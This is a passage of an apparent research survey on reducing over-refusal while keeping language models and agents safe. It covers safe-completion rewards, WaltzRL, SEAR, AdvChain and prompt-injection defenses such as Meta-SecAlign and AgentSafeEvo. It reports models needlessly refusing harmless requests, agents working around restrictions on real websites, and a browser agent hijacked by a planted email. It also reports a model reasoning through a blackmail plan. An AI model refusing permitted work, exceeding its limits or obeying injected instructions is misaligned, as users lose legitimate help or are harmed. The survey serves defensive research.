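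Requests like this are called dual-use, because the same information can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safe-completion training scores what the reply contains instead of guessing why the user asked. The reward for a reply is

$$r=h\times s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Severe violations of the safety policy get $s=0$ and borderline ones get intermediate values. A reply can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why it can't and offering a useful alternative. With invented scores for the fireworks question:

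| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Relevant standards and general guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Adding the scores instead would reward a completely unsafe but helpful reply as much as a completely safe but useless one, whereas multiplying them gives both zero. However, a reply with a small safety violation can still receive a higher product than a safer, less helpful one. In this example, the full specifications would receive a higher reward than the general guidance if their safety score were above 0.6.

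Allowing partial answers also changes when the model should refuse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the penalty is 10 for answering a harmful request and 1 for refusing a harmless one. If the model can only answer or refuse, it should refuse once the chance of harm exceeds about 9%. Suppose it can also give a partial answer, with a penalty of 0.3 if the request is harmless and 0.5 if it is harmful. The model should then give the partial answer when the chance of harm is between about 3% and 58%, and refuse only above that.

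Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on examples of direct answers, safe partial answers, and refusals that suggest alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing around whether a reply would make harm materially easier. The model still refuses a user who states a plan to blow up a building, even if the user asks for general information.

### Safer replies, and better refusals

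Yuan and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence. They compared two models resembling OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the prompt was dual-use and about equally safe otherwise. On a separate sample about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30%.

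Most of the improvement in helpfulness came from prompts that the model was right not to answer in full. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a 1-to-4 scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so more polite and informative refusals raise the score. Better refusals are useful, but they are a different improvement from refusing fewer harmless requests.

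Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair shifted in the same direction. Milder failures lower $C_H$ in the refusal rule, which raises the threshold for refusing.

Counting refusals can miss this kind of progress. OR-Bench counts indirect refusals as refusals, so a reply that declines to give the specifications but then offers real help could count against the model. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that take both images and text, therefore scores safe completions separately.

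The wording of training replies can matter even without a new reward. *Refuse without Refusal* also fine-tuned models on the reasons for declining, with the refusal sentence removed. These models refused fewer harmless prompts, and they did not comply with harmful requests consistently more often on any of four further safety tests, which included jailbreaks.

### A second model that suggests revisions

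*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, which pairs a conversation model with a cooperative feedback model instead of an attacker. The conversation model drafts a reply, and the feedback model decides whether the draft is unsafe or needlessly refuses. If the draft does either, the feedback model suggests a change and the conversation model revises the draft. In one example, a user asks for legitimate ways to disguise the source of income and the conversation model refuses. The feedback model suggests discussing blind trusts in general terms, and the revised reply does so.

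Both models start as Llama 3.1 8B. They train on 10,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench. The conversation model gets 1 for a reply that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is

$$0.65\,\Delta\,\ell+0.25\,\ell+0.1\,f.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the conversation model's reward after the revision minus its reward before, $\ell$ is 1 if the feedback model judged the draft correctly, and $f$ is 1 if its output has the right format. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, the feedback model gets more reward when the conversation model does better.

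Only the feedback model learns in the first stage of training. The conversation model also learns in the second stage, which drops the formula's middle term. By then most drafts are fine, so rewarding correct judgments alone could teach the feedback model to approve everything. But the remaining formula doesn't penalize the feedback model for making a good draft worse, because it can do so only by misjudging the draft, which sets $\ell$ to 0 and cancels the negative $\Delta$. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, full training raised the share of drafts the feedback model intervened on from 29.9% to 43.1%, although needless refusals fell from 35.1% to 9.9%.

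The table compares WaltzRL with simpler approaches. WaltzRL's training did not include FORTRESS, a set of harmful and harmless prompts about national security and public safety.

| Method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | FORTRESS attacks that succeed | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless FORTRESS prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
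| Original model with a safety filter | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Two models, no training | 19.4% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| One model, same reward | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Training one model with the same reward removed most of the needless refusals on OR-Bench, where the test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, with duplicates removed. The second model mainly improved robustness, and this gain carried over to FORTRESS. The reduction in refusals did not carry over in the same way, perhaps because the original model refused few harmless FORTRESS prompts.

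The content of the feedback matters as well as the verdict. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained conversation model feedback in the form of a stock sentence based on perfectly correct judgments, it still refused 28.2% of OR-Bench prompts. A model that has just declined a risky-looking request seems to need feedback that gives a reason to change its answer.

Rewarding improvement instead of the quality of the final reply cut average attack success from 8.4% to 3.7% but raised average over-refusal from 6.7% to 7.6%. By the break-even rule, this trade-off is worthwhile if more than about 16% of these suspicious-looking prompts are harmful.

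WaltzRL's main reward doesn't measure usefulness, so a vague answer to a harmless prompt gets the same reward as a good one. Quality on ordinary requests changed little, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 26.0% compared with 26.8% for the original model. That test provides little evidence about answers to borderline prompts, where vagueness is most likely.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

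Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that this reasoning often only justifies a decision the model has already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The models rarely considered how to carry out a harmful request, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful.

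Their method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), rewards a model for exploring the harmful reading of a harmful prompt and then giving a safe answer. They expect a model that has worked through the harmful reading to be better at recognizing when a prompt is harmless. For reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, the rewards are

$$r_h(z)=\min\left(M(z),\,0.3\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_s(y)=1-M(y),$$

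where $M$ is the highest harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, that OpenAI's moderation classifier gives the text. Half the training prompts are harmless, and on those the reward is for a helpful answer.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then trained only on outputs whose answers were not yet fully safe. Because safe answers usually follow safe reasoning, the model instead made both safer and stopped exploring.

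A small example with invented scores shows why a single total works badly. The training algorithm compares several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward.

| Output | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the rewards for reasoning and answer are combined into one total, the outputs tie and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Scoring the two parts separately reinforces A's reasoning and B's answer, the combination Kim and Kumar want. When they did this, the reasoning became moderately more harmful and the answers stayed safe.

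### How the small model compares with larger ones

Kim and Kumar report that SEAR, with 1.5 billion parameters, resists attacks better and refuses less than the 7-billion-parameter version of TARS, an earlier safety-trained reasoning model. On a score that combines the share of attacks resisted with the share of harmless prompts answered, SEAR gets 0.930 and TARS gets 0.909. The same small model scored 0.892 when trained with a reward for the answer alone, and 0.910 with the added rewards.

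The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared scores, which is a poor measure of balance. A model that refuses everything resists 100% of attacks, answers no harmless prompts and scores 0.71, slightly more than the 0.70 for a model at 70% on both measures. SEAR's score of 0.930 rules out a failure that large, because it requires at least 85% on each measure. But a lead of 0.02 could come from either measure.

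A separate test replaced the start of each model's reasoning with several harmful sentences and let the model continue. The table gives the average safety of the final answers on two sets of harmful prompts, where 1 is safest.

| Model | ClearHarm | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR 1.5B | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Same starting model, added rewards | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Same starting model, answer reward only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
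| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |

SEAR did better than a model about 20 times its size, but the Qwen3 models had not had this safety training. SEAR's advantage over the same small model trained on added rewards is less than 0.02 on either set.

### Harmful reasoning as a hazard

Rewarding harmful reasoning is dangerous if anyone can read or reuse it. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the prompt asks for a guide to blackmailing someone with explicit images. SEAR reasons through how to get the images and what to demand, then politely declines in its answer. A product that displayed the reasoning would give the user much of what the answer withholds. Training another model on SEAR's full outputs would pass on the harmful passages too, and an automated monitor that looks for dangerous reasoning would raise constant false alarms.

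SEAR's reasoning is also specific to each request. Another model could always pick out the original prompt from ten candidates by reading that reasoning alone. Kim and Kumar present this as evidence of real exploration, but it also means the harmful text is more than generic toxic language.

Kim and Kumar's safeguard is to cap the reasoning reward at 0.3. The cap removes the incentive for more harmful reasoning but doesn't penalize it, so reasoning with a harmfulness score of 0.9 gets the same reward as reasoning with a score of 0.3. In the experiment with added rewards, harmfulness rose well beyond what was useful despite the cap. Subtracting reward for scores above 0.3 would be a stronger limit. Hiding the reasoning would protect users of a hosted service, but it wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that the reasoning could be harmful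 and say the work is for research only.

Two later methods avoid the problem by rewarding safe reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores the safety of both the reasoning and the answer on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it drops the safety score and gives 1 for a fully helpful reply and 0 for a full refusal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmless prompts, its reward uses all three scores and includes a minimum, so that safety doesn't dominate the reward for a safe reply that is of little use.

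### Correcting needless hesitation

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) teach models to recover from mistakes in their reasoning by imitation instead of reward. They noticed that when a model refuses a harmless prompt, its reasoning often starts out helpful and then one unnecessary doubt grows into a refusal. They had another model write such doubts into 200 examples of good reasoning, each followed by a correction and a helpful answer. Another 800 examples show a model starting to go along with a harmful request and then stopping.

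On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, AdvChain cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 26.0% to 9.0%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%. STAR-1, a method that trains on flawless safety reasoning, was worse on both measures, at 17.3% and 42.0%. However, Zhu and colleagues describe STAR-1's training data as harmful prompts, so some of AdvChain's advantage may come simply from including harmless ones. A fair control would add 200 harmless examples without the hesitation. Within AdvChain's training mix, more examples of hesitation reduced refusals but made attacks more successful.

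### Separating look-alike prompts first

A third approach changes how the model represents prompts before it learns to refuse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers on three models' internal activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers worked well on ordinary prompts but tended to label as harmful the prompts that the models needlessly refused.

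*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) explains how this overlap spreads refusals. Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt $x$ changes its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to $K(x',x)$, which measures how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. This similarity stays high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout ordinary safety training.

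The method adds a contrastive stage before ordinary safety training. This stage pushes apart the model's internal representations of 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes. Each cell below gives the results for safety training alone, with the look-alikes added as ordinary training examples, and with the contrastive stage, in that order.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
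|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72% / 69% / 83% | 72% / 77% / 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% / 53% / 71% | 95% / 95% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 59% / 85% | 93% / 91% / 91% |

The same look-alikes helped much more in the contrastive stage than as ordinary examples. The method also did well on XSTest, but its look-alikes came from XSTest, so OR-Bench is the better test. The two larger models lost some quality, and their answers won only about 46% of comparisons with answers from models given safety training alone.

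### Adaptive attacks and model size

| Method | Largest model tested | Attacks in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion | GPT-5 Thinking | Prompts from real users |
| WaltzRL | Two 8B models | Fixed jailbreaks |
| SEAR | 1.5B | PAIR and GCG |
| AdvChain | 7B | Fixed jailbreaks and altered reasoning |
| Contrastive stage | 8B | Fixed harmful prompts |

Only SEAR's main results include attacks that adapt to the model under test, and those results cover a single small model. In these attacks, Kim and Kumar used GCG to make the model begin its reasoning with chosen text. SEAR trains the model to recover from harmful reasoning, so the attack can produce that text and the model can still answer safely. Running GCG against the final answer would be a harder test.

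AdvChain's test of altered reasoning is described as adaptive, but it doesn't adapt to each model. Zhu and colleagues built 150 misleading openings from one base model's reasoning and used them on every model. Teaching recovery by imitation may also be less robust than teaching it by reward. When Kim and Kumar trained a small model on written examples of recovery, it generalized less well than SEAR, especially to jailbreaks. An attacker has to get past both of WaltzRL's models, which should make attacks harder, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are stronger than the fixed ones they used.

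Safe-completion has the best evidence at scale, but the least evidence from tests under deliberate attack. OpenAI's adaptive tests of GPT-6 Astra don't provide that evidence, because they compare whole models rather than training methods. Partial answers also create a new risk, because the reward scores one reply at a time. An attacker could collect general guidance from many conversations and combine it into something that no single reply would have contained. Testing for this would mean giving an attacker many separate conversations and scoring what it could assemble.

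## Do agents trained against hostile instructions still do ordinary tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out a task over many steps. It reads text that its user didn't write, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted email telling it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and it sends the letter instead of writing the reply.

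An agent that finds a planted instruction should ignore it and carry on with the user's task. The user is innocent, so dropping the whole task fails them even when the agent has spotted a real attack. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, because there the user is the attacker.

### Over-caution in an agent

If a user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, the agent has to act on the letter. An agent that has learned to ignore everything resembling an instruction will leave the payment unchanged. Another agent might abandon a task because a help page mentions passwords, or ask permission before every click. OpenAI sensibly designed its browser agent to ask before making purchases or sending emails, but an agent that needs approval for every step saves the user little work.

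Agents can also be too bold. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Caution is therefore not a single quantity that training raises or lowers.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it can't use its tools well enough to carry out an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo, a common test, gives agents simulated tasks with tools such as files and payments, and measures how many they complete with and without an attack. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo tasks, but it completed only 2 of 40 tasks when nobody attacked it. In one task, it wrote out a plan instead of calling a tool.

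### A shortcut that silenced the user

*SecAlign* (2024) is a method for training models to ignore injected text. The trainer takes an ordinary request with data attached and inserts an unrelated request into the data. The user might ask for a recipe, with data that reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The model learns to prefer the recipe to an answer about yoga, using the same loss as AdvGame's defender. StruQ, an earlier method, had resisted more attacks but often ignored the user's request too. SecAlign seemed to avoid this, with little loss of answer quality on an 8-billion-parameter model.

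*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B became much worse at ordinary agent tasks after SecAlign training. SecAlign always puts the injected request at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read. In an agent's prompt, that instruction is often the user's request, which follows a list of standing instructions. The model gave no response to some of these requests.

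Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected requests at the start of the data. It also uses the original model's answers as training targets, so training doesn't push the model toward another model's style. The table gives AgentDojo results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Position of injected request | Source of target answers | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
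| No defensive training | – | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| End (SecAlign) | Older model | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| End | Model itself | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Start or end | Older model | 15.5% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 7.7% |
| Start or end (Meta-SecAlign) | Model itself | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

Either change alone leaves the agent nearly useless. Yet the three agents in the table that are worst at ordinary tasks would rank best on attack success alone. If 100 of every 10,000 tasks contained an injection, then at these rates SecAlign would prevent about two more hijackings than Meta-SecAlign but leave about 7,800 more tasks unfinished.

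Only this Llama model completed more tasks after the training, up from 59.8%. Before the training, it had often failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop. The completion rates of three other models fell by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model to rewrite commands without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training, so it had not simply learned to ignore commands. That doesn't test whether the model would act on the landlord's letter when the user wants it to.

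The robustness is limited. GCG attacks computed against the trained 70B model succeeded 47.1% of the time on a simpler test without tools, compared with 98.1% for the original model.

### AgentSafeEvo

Meta-SecAlign trains on simple, fixed attacks. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an attacker and an agent together, extending chat-based co-training to tool use. Both start as Qwen3 8B. The attacker writes the user's query, the tool descriptions and the tool results. Its six kinds of attack include injected instructions, false information and jailbreaks. Half of the 12,000 seed tasks are harmless.

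A judge model scores each run for safety and for whether the agent did the legitimate part of the task:

| What the agent does | Safety | Usefulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the attack and finishes the task | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Stops safely without finishing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Finishes the task but also obeys the attacker | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Obeys the attacker and doesn't finish | −1 | −1 | −2 |

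If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns +2. The attacker receives the negative of the agent's average reward over several runs.

These rewards discourage giving up. Suppose the agent has a probability $q$ of being hijacked if it continues, and a hijacked agent never finishes its task. Continuing then has an expected reward of $2-4q$, which is better than giving up whenever $q$ is below 50%. That threshold is much too high for an agent with access to a bank account, and a trainer could lower it by giving safety more weight.

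As in SEAR's training, runs with equal rewards teach the agent nothing, yet the attacker earns most from tasks on which every run fails completely. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the updates to both models by a weight for each task:

$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_k|\sigma_k-\bar\sigma|}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on task $i$, $\bar\sigma$ is the average of these deviations over the tasks written from the same seed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weighting. With $\lambda=0.5$ and invented rewards:

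| Task | Agent's rewards in four runs | $\sigma_i$ | Weight | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 0.75 | +2 |
| Mixed | +2, +2, −2, −2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Easy | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 0 | 0.75 | −2 |

The weight favors tasks that the learner solves some of the time, as the learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues does. But it only weakens the attacker's preference for hopeless tasks, because they still earn the attacker the highest reward.

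Wang and colleagues had attackers from different stages of training write tasks from 100 seeds kept out of training. The initial attacker succeeded against the original agent 55.81% of the time, and the final attacker 92.59%. The final attacker's success rate fell to 49.82% against the final agent, a large improvement that still left about half the attacks succeeding.

Wang and colleagues also trained an agent against the initial attacker, which kept generating new tasks but was not updated. ALFWorld and ToolHop are benchmarks without attacks. ALFWorld tests planning in a simulated environment, and ToolHop has questions that require several tools in sequence.

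| Training | Attack success (Agent-SafetyBench) | ALFWorld tasks completed | ToolHop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0% | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| Learning attacker, no weights | 22.9% | 36.7% | 40.1% |
| Learning attacker, weights for attacker only | 14.1% | 29.1% | 40.8% |
| AgentSafeEvo (weights for both) | 17.8% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

Performance on ordinary tasks rose along with robustness, and accuracy on a third test, which used single function calls, stayed at about 66%. The fixed attacker and the unweighted learning attacker differed only in whether the attacker learned, and training against the one that learned gave better results on every measure. The version with the lowest attack success did slightly worse on ALFWorld than the untrained agent, so a trainer who chose a version by attack success alone would have picked the wrong one.

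The gains don't show that attacks themselves make agents better at ordinary work. About two-thirds of the improvement on ToolHop had already appeared with the fixed attacker, and some of it may come from practice with tools. Training an agent for as long on harmless tasks alone would show whether the attacks contribute.

Another co-training method, *CoDeL* (2026), also mixes clean tool results with attacked ones and uses a prompt instructing the agent to continue the harmless task where possible.

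### What the large developers report

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that had already fooled the model. For each injection, the trainers generated replies and kept those that ignored the attack and still did what the user had asked, such as summarizing an email. Across six combinations of tool and attack method, average attack success fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. The strongest attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time with a calendar tool left out of training. A large set of attacks written against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, so testing with old attacks would have hidden this weakness.

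Adding a warning not to reveal private information cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the warning could also stop an agent from giving an airline a passport number when the user asks it to.

Google DeepMind concludes that the training did not harm general ability, citing Gemini 2.5's score of 1392 on LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. This is weak evidence about agents because the score doesn't measure whether they finish tasks with tools, and it compares Gemini 2.5 with rival models instead of with a version of Gemini 2.5 that didn't receive this training.

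OpenAI trains an attacker with reinforcement learning and lets it test each injection on a simulated copy of the browser agent before committing to it. The agent then trains mainly on attacks that currently defeat it. Gupta and colleagues found that concentrating on the hardest jailbreaks made chat models refuse more harmless prompts, so it is worth checking whether OpenAI's agent still completes ordinary tasks. In its account, OpenAI reports neither how often the agent completes them nor how often attacks succeed.

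Anthropic trains Claude by exposing it to prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarding it for recognizing them and refusing to comply. Its description of this training doesn't mention a reward for finishing the user's task. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's newest safeguards added.

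| Model and test | Attack success | Ordinary agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 14.7% → 1.9% | 59.8% → 84.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B, web browsing | 2.4% → 0% | 62.2% → 59.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Qwen3.6 27B, AgentDojo | 26.7% → 2.2% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
| AgentSafeEvo, Qwen3 8B | 22.2% → 6.2% (AgentDojo) | 30.3% → 43.7% (ALFWorld) |
| Gemini 2.0 → 2.5, email and calendar | 89% → 42% | Missing (chat rating only) |
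| OpenAI's browser agent | Missing | Missing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, browser | 1.4% | Missing |

Attack success has fallen further in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could produce that result. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

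OpenAI's models are more robust to direct attacks, which appear in the conversation, than to indirect attacks, which appear in outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

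An agent that abandoned every page containing an instruction could also score 100% on tests like these. Opus 5's low over-refusal rate doesn't rule out this behavior, because Anthropic measures it on harmless requests, separately from prompt injection. A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless cybersecurity requests.

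### False alarms on harmless text

Many developers also put a classifier in front of the agent to filter out suspicious text. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test of how often such filters flag harmless text. The researchers found words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, then had language models write harmless sentences around them. The test has 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

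*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), published in September, gives results for current safety classifiers, including its own LLaDA-Guard:

| Classifier | Flagged with one trigger word | Flagged with three |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |

Only Granite's increase, from 2 sentences to 12, is clearly too large to be due to chance. A score of zero is good only if the classifier also catches attacks.

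Small false-alarm rates add up over a long task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 pages has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Google DeepMind tested a filter for improbable text at a 1% false-alarm rate, which it considered high, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

In Wang and colleagues' results, adding Meta's Prompt Guard 2 to the untrained Qwen3 8B cut attack success on AgentDojo from 22.2% to 16.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 53.6% to 47.4%. The filter may have removed text that the agent needed. NotInject can't measure this effect on tasks because it tests the filter alone. A fuller test would put harmless instructions, such as the landlord's letter, into an agent's files and count how often the agent still finished the job.
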